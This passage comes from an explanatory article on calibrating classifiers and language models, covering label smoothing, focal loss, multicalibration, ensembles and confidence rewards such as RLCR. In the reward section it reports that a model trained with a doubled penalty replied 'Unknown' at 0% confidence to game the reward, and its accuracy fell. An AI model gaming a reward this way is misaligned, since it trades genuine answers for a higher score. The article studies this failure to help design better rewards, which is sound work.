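| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

Fitting the temperature to labeled answers gave 0.015 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen, so calibration for those two models was only slightly worse without labels. Gemma improved the most but was still the worst calibrated of the three.

The approach has a theoretical gap, because a base model that is calibrated overall need not be calibrated on the questions where the post-trained model agrees with it. Suppose the base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 700. The post-trained model gives the same answer on 750 of them, and 600 of those answers, or 80%, are right. Matching the base model's 70% would therefore make the post-trained model too cautious on those questions. Its answers to the other 250 are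 probably less reliable, so the two errors may roughly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

These methods also require a calibrated base model. Developers of commercial models rarely release one, so outsiders can use the methods only on open models. *BaseCal* (2026) extends the evidence beyond multiple-choice questions by showing that base models in three families were better calibrated than their post-trained versions on questions with free-form answers. It uses the base model to score the post-trained model's responses.

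### Does recalibration leave subgroups wrong?

All the yes/no methods above apply the same correction to every case with the same forecast, so they can't help when groups have opposite errors. An earlier section described a platform whose prices of 30% and 70% were each 10 points too low for elections and 10 points too high for conflicts. Its pooled curve is perfect, so recalibration would leave every price unchanged.

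Multicalibration algorithms address this objection by correcting each forecast based on the group as well as the forecast's value. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018. The algorithm searches a list of groups for a group and forecast value where the average outcome differs from the forecast by more than a set tolerance. It adds the difference to those forecasts and repeats the search until no such gap remains.

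The search must end, because each correction lowers the Brier score. If the combination contains a share $s$ of all cases and the gap is $\Delta$, the score falls by

$$s\,(2\Delta^2 - \Delta^2) = s\,\Delta^2 .$$

On the platform, each of the four combinations holds a quarter of the contracts and has a gap of 10 points. Correcting each one therefore lowers the score by 0.0025, and all four corrections lower it from 0.21 to 0.20. The gain is in refinement and comes from knowing which contracts are about elections.

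Groups may overlap, so correcting the forecasts for women can open a gap among people over 60, which the algorithm then corrects. It can't return to earlier forecasts, because every correction lowers the Brier score. If the algorithm tolerates gaps of up to 5 percentage points and ignores combinations with less than 1% of the cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.000025. The score can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 40,000 corrections.

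This argument depends on the gaps being real, but in a finite sample many are due to chance. With 100 contracts in each combination, the platform's 10-point gaps are only a little more than two standard errors. An algorithm that checks thousands of small combinations will find many gaps that are due to chance, and correcting them makes new forecasts worse.

When data are scarce, fitting one number per group often works better than the full algorithm. Adding 0.49 to the logit of every election price turns 30% and 70% into 41% and 79%, close to the true 40% and 80%, and subtracting 0.49 corrects conflict prices similarly. The full algorithm is more useful when the groups are numerous, overlap and contain plenty of cases. Both methods require a record of which group each case belongs to. For example, a hospital that doesn't record its patients' first language can't correct forecasts that are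 wrong for speakers of a particular language.

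## Can training itself be changed to give calibrated probabilities?

Recalibration corrects a finished model, but developers can also change the training so that less correction is needed. Most methods for classifiers reduce how strongly training pushes forecasts on the training cases toward 100%. This counteracts the overconfidence that comes from fitting a finite data set, but some methods would make a model underconfident if it were trained on unlimited data. For language models that state their confidence in words, the main proposal is to reward calibrated confidence as well as correct answers.

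### Label smoothing

A classifier normally trains toward a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$y'_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05. In the earlier example of a model fitted to two patients, the weight grew without limit. With these targets it stops at $\ln 19$, or about 2.94, where the forecast is 95%. The true probability was 70%, so the forecast is still too high by 25 percentage points. Setting $\alpha = 0.6$ would have given the right forecast, but that value could not have been determined from the data on two patients.

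The bias remains even with unlimited data. If the true probability is $q$, the average target is $0.9q + 0.05$, which is also the forecast that minimizes the loss. A true probability of 99% becomes a forecast of about 94%, 70% becomes 68%, and this forecast never exceeds 95%.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared smoothing with temperature scaling. These are their ECEs:

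| Task | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet images | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Next token in English-to-German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Label smoothing achieved most of the improvement in calibration without a separate correction, and it hardly changed the accuracy of the image classifiers. In translation, it improved the quality of the output, but its log loss was worse than that of a model trained without smoothing at every temperature tested.

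Smoothing also removes information about which wrong classes resemble the right one, because it trains the network to treat all wrong classes alike. This matters when engineers use one network's probabilities to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but a small network distilled from the smoothed network made more errors than one distilled from the unsmoothed network (0.91% against 0.74%).

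### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the penalty on cases that the network already gets right with high confidence. If the network gives the correct class probability $p$, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \ln p .$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is log loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, showed that the gradient for the network's last layer is the log-loss gradient multiplied by

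$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p .$$

At $\gamma = 3$, this factor is about 0.39 for a training case with probability 50% and only 0.004 for one with 90%. Once the network is fairly confident about a case, that case has almost no further effect on the weights. In the two-patient example, the weight still grows forever, but each tenfold increase in training steps adds about 0.6 to it instead of 2.3.

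Focal loss is not a proper score. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that with two classes, the forecast that minimizes it is always underconfident unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. They also found the exact correction. If the loss-minimizing forecasts are $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the true probability of class $k$ is

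$$q_k = \frac{p_k/g(p_k)}{\sum_j p_j/g(p_j)} .$$

For two classes, the formula gives these forecasts, shown next to those from label smoothing:

| True probability | Label smoothing, $\alpha=0.1$ | Focal loss, $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 86% | 65% |
| 99% | 94% | 78% |

This bias is large, yet focal loss often improves calibration in practice because it offsets overconfidence from overfitting. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the size of the network and the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, the best $\gamma$ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. It rose to 3 when they cut the largest network's training data to a tenth, so networks that overfit more needed a larger bias to offset their overconfidence.

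The exact correction for focal loss can therefore worsen calibration. It did so on CIFAR-10, where the bias was useful, but it improved calibration on a larger collection of house-number images. Uncorrected focal loss did worse than log loss on most of 30 other data sets. Combining focal loss with label smoothing also worked badly, because both push forecasts in the same direction.

A milder option is to train on the Brier score, which halves the weight's growth rate in the two-patient example. Because the score is proper, training on it adds no bias when data are unlimited.

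### Penalties on calibration error

A more direct approach is to add a measure of miscalibration to the training loss. ECE itself is unsuitable because of its jumps at bin borders. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2018), therefore proposed a smooth substitute. For $m$ cases with confidence $r_i$ in the top answer, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the penalty is the square root of

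$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,e^{-\lvert r_i-r_j\rvert/0.4}.$$

Each term multiplies the errors of two cases, with more weight if their confidence is similar. If the network is overconfident throughout some range, the errors there are mostly negative and their products add up. In the 200-forecast record, combining each forecast with its complement gives 4 fewer right answers than expected at 70% confidence and 6 fewer at 90%. The penalty is then

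$$\frac{\sqrt{4^2+6^2+2(4)(6)e^{-0.5}}}{200} \approx 0.045,$$

slightly below the ECE of 0.05. It can be computed on the batches of about 100 cases that training already uses, and it added no more than 10% to the training time.

The log loss still has to supply the refinement, because always stating the base rate also brings the penalty to zero.

In the original experiments, the penalty cut the ECE of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.043 to 0.012 and that of a CIFAR-100 network from 0.196 to 0.069. But Mukhoti and colleagues found almost no benefit in their tests, where ECE went from 0.044 to 0.046 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.175 to 0.153 on CIFAR-100. This is probably due to a limitation that the original paper points out. If the network classifies every training case correctly, raising its confidence to 100% removes all the errors $c_i - r_i$, so the penalty pushes in the same direction as the log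 loss.

### Does the advantage survive temperature scaling?

Because temperature scaling is so cheap, a new training method should be compared with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues made this comparison on eleven combinations of data and network. The table gives five of them, with the ECE before and after scaling:

| Data | Log loss | Brier score | Kernel penalty | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
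|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.175, 0.034 | 0.065, 0.036 | 0.153, 0.024 | 0.078, 0.040 | 0.045, 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.044, 0.014 | 0.018, 0.011 | 0.046, 0.012 | 0.030, 0.017 | 0.016, 0.010 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.153, 0.055 | 0.044, 0.041 | 0.130, 0.056 | 0.152, 0.065 | 0.018, 0.018 |
| News articles | 0.179, 0.024 | 0.136, 0.032 | 0.155, 0.068 | 0.048, 0.025 | 0.069, 0.022 |
| Movie reviews | 0.074, 0.026 | 0.090, 0.028 | 0.050, 0.040 | 0.048, 0.041 | 0.092, 0.018 |

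(The three image rows are for a ResNet-50. Focal loss here uses $\gamma = 5$ for training cases whose correct class has a probability below 20%, and $\gamma=3$ for the rest.)

Log loss with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than focal loss without it in eight of the eleven combinations. Focal loss was therefore not a good replacement for recalibration. But when both networks used temperature scaling, focal loss was better in all eleven, although the differences on CIFAR-10 were too small to matter.

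Label smoothing did worse than log loss in all eleven once both had a fitted temperature, probably in part because a single temperature can't undo the smoothing. The 94% forecast in the earlier table needs a temperature of 0.60 to return to 99%, while the 68% forecast needs 0.89 to return to 70%.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, label smoothing barely changed the ECE but made the network underconfident instead of overconfident. The network trained on log loss needed a temperature of 1.4 to correct its overconfidence, while the smoothed one needed 0.7 to correct its underconfidence. On the movie reviews, focal loss raised the ECE and produced a network that needed a temperature of 0.7. The reviews have only two classes, and with two classes focal loss is always biased toward underconfidence.

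According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), the influential paper *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. The label smoothing results above agree with this, but the focal loss results don't. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found almost no correlation between the ECEs of CIFAR-10 networks before and after temperature scaling. An engineer who plans to recalibrate should therefore ignore the ECE before recalibration when choosing a training method.

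### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the forecasts of several models. As earlier sections noted, this reduces overconfidence but can make calibrated models underconfident, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be calibrated forecasts of the same event and $\bar f$ their average. Calibration implies $E[y f_i] = E[f_i^2]$ for each of them, and averaging these equations gives

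$$E\big[(y-\bar f)\,\bar f\,\big] = E\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2\right] = D .$$

The right-hand side, $D$, measures how much the models disagree. If they disagree at all, the left-hand side is positive, so events happen more often than forecast when $\bar f$ is high and less often when it is low.

A straight line fitted to outcomes against the average forecast has a slope of $1 + D/\text{Var}(\bar f)$. If each model has a slope of $s$ instead of 1, and all have the same average forecast, the ensemble's slope is

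$$s\left(1+\frac{D}{\text{Var}(\bar f)}\right).$$

In the 200-forecast record, $s$ is about 0.83. If several forecasters had records like this one, the average of their forecasts would have a slope of exactly 1 if individual forecasts typically differed from the average by about 13 percentage points. With less disagreement the average would still be overconfident, and with more it would be underconfident.

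An ensemble's networks disagree more on distorted photographs, which helps explain why ensembles did so well in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments. But nothing ensures that averaging their predictions lowers confidence by the right amount. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that combining ensembles with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) can harm calibration. This may be because augmentation has already made the individual networks less confident.

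If held-out cases are available, the engineer should recalibrate the ensemble's average prediction, not the individual models. The main drawback of an ensemble is the extra computation, because ten networks take about ten times as much to train and run as one.

### Stopping for refinement, then recalibrating

Engineers often save a network after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest log loss on held-out cases. Berta and colleagues showed that this can be the wrong version, because calibration and refinement are usually at their best at different times. Suppose the held-out log loss splits as follows (the numbers are made up):

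| Passes through the data | Calibration term | Refinement term | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The usual rule keeps the version from pass 100. With perfect recalibration, that version's log loss would fall to 0.30, but the pass 200 version's would fall to 0.27. Since recalibration can remove the calibration term later, the engineer should choose the version with the lowest refinement term.

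Berta and colleagues estimate that term by fitting a temperature to the held-out cases after each pass and recording the log loss that remains, which adds little work. Choosing by accuracy is simpler but less reliable, since accuracy depends only on each forecast's top answer.

They trained two kinds of network on three image collections, ten times each. After temperature scaling, the versions chosen by the new rule had a lower log loss on test images than those chosen by the usual rule. The new rule also helped on most of the 65 larger tabular data sets, for both neural networks and boosted decision trees. On small or easy data sets the results were less clear, partly because the rule can overfit a small held-out set.

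In the same paper, Berta and colleagues used a mathematical model of logistic regression with many features, varying the strength of a penalty on the weights instead of the length of training. When most features were equally informative, calibration was best under a stronger penalty than refinement was, which resembles what happens with images. But when a few useful features were hidden among many poor ones, refinement was best under the stronger penalty, so early overconfidence is not the only possible pattern. Choosing the penalty by refinement lowered the final log loss by between almost nothing and 25%, depending on the setting.

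Mukhoti and colleagues tried keeping the version with the lowest held-out ECE instead. With log loss, this improved calibration on the test images but significantly increased the number of errors.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reward training raises a different problem for language models. Suppose a model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has an expected value of $p$ whatever $c$ is. If developers subtract the squared gap between $c$ and the outcome, the expected reward becomes

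$$p-\big[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\big] = p^2-(c-p)^2 .$$

The expected reward is highest at $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true probability of being correct, and when it does, answers that are more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed this reward in 2025 as part of a method called RLCR, and proved that it has both properties.

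Both parts of the reward are necessary, and so is the balance between them. The table gives the expected reward for stating the true chance under four schemes:

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Penalty only | Correctness minus penalty | Correctness minus twice the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
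| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the penalty is the whole reward, a model can earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With a double penalty, doing this still earns more on average than giving the model's best answer whenever that answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* works out which rewards avoid the problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If reporting the true probability $p$ of being right maximizes expected reward, the slope of that maximum with respect to $p$ is $f(p)-g(p)$. Answers that are more likely to be right therefore always earn a higher expected reward as long as $f(p) > g(p)$ for every $p$.

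The researchers tested the theory on three small open models, Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two collections of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and HotpotQA, in which a model answers questions from supplied texts. They also made a harder version of HotpotQA by removing two of the texts at random. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 on this version was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
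|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double penalty reduced accuracy most on hard questions, as the theory predicts. In some cases the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under the same reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath-103K but barely changed on BigMath.

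The calibration curves for BigMath also matched the theory. Training with the single Brier penalty left Qwen2.5 well calibrated. The researchers also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence, and the models' average errors generally shifted in the intended direction. Qwen3 on DeepMath-103K was the exception, and many of its responses were in an invalid format.

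A reward that encourages calibrated confidence can still lower accuracy. One of the schemes gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the chance of being right, and it rises with that chance. Training with this reward produced good calibration on BigMath, but on DeepMath-103K it lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 points compared with rewarding correctness alone. One possible reason is that the expected reward rises very little when the model improves on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only about 0.016, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary reward.

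### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

The Brier penalty has a milder version of this weakness. The slope of $p^2$ is $2p$, so the combined reward gives a weaker incentive to improve answers than a reward for correctness alone when the chance of success is below 50%, and a stronger one when it is above 50%. This may explain part of a trade-off that Ma and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. RLCR lowered accuracy on the two AIME competitions, where the model was right less than half the time, but raised it on three easier mathematics tests.

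Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a conflict between the training signals for accuracy and calibration, and their method keeps the signals apart. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, and then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens before the marker, and the reward for confidence adjusts only those after it. The results below use the confidence that the model stated:

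| Reward | MATH-500: accuracy, ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy, ECE | Average of five tests: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 88.0%, 0.105 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 57.4%, 0.372 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 90.2%, 0.051 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 56.5%, 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 90.2%, 0.049 | 41.6%, 0.188 | 60.8%, 0.128 |

Separating the rewards improved calibration only slightly more than RLCR did, so its main advantage over RLCR is higher accuracy. The AIME has just 30 problems, so a 9-point gap is weak evidence by itself. But RLCR was also less accurate on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, where it scored 26.7%, compared with 31.4% for separate rewards and 32.0% for rewarding correctness alone.

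The confidence reward in this method is also flawed because it uses unsquared distance, which is not a proper score, as the first section showed for rain forecasts. The reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the share of right answers among eight attempts at the question with the result of the current attempt. Suppose the model is right on 70% of attempts, can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. If the eight attempts match the 70% rate, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating 85% every time, because that matches the more common target.

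Ma and colleagues prove that their approach produces honest confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper score, and their reward is not one. Putting a Brier penalty on the confidence tokens alone would fix this while keeping the two signals separate.

### When is changing the training worth it?

Recalibration cannot separate cases that the model has given the same forecast. After Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward for correctness alone, its stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Recalibrating these confidences could achieve little more than replacing them all with the model's average accuracy. Right answers had the higher confidence 75% of the time with RLCR, and 91% with separate rewards on the 2024 AIME. Changing the reward is worthwhile for stated confidence because it adds information that no later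 correction could recover.

The case for changing training is weaker for an image classifier whose probabilities already separate easy images from hard ones. A new loss also means retraining the network. *h-calibration* (2025), which proposes a rival recalibration method, adds that changes to training tend to lower accuracy. That objection is minor for focal loss, which raised the error rate by at most 1.3 percentage points in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests and often lowered it. More seriously, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods for improving confidence estimates make a classifier's mistakes harder to detect. A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist could be worse off with such a method even if the method improved ECE.

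For most classifiers, the sensible default is to train on log loss, choose the stopping point by refinement and then recalibrate. Training another model with a different loss is worthwhile only if it has a lower log loss on new cases than the first model after both are recalibrated. An ensemble is worth using mainly when conditions are likely to change after training, or when there are too few labeled cases to fit a correction.
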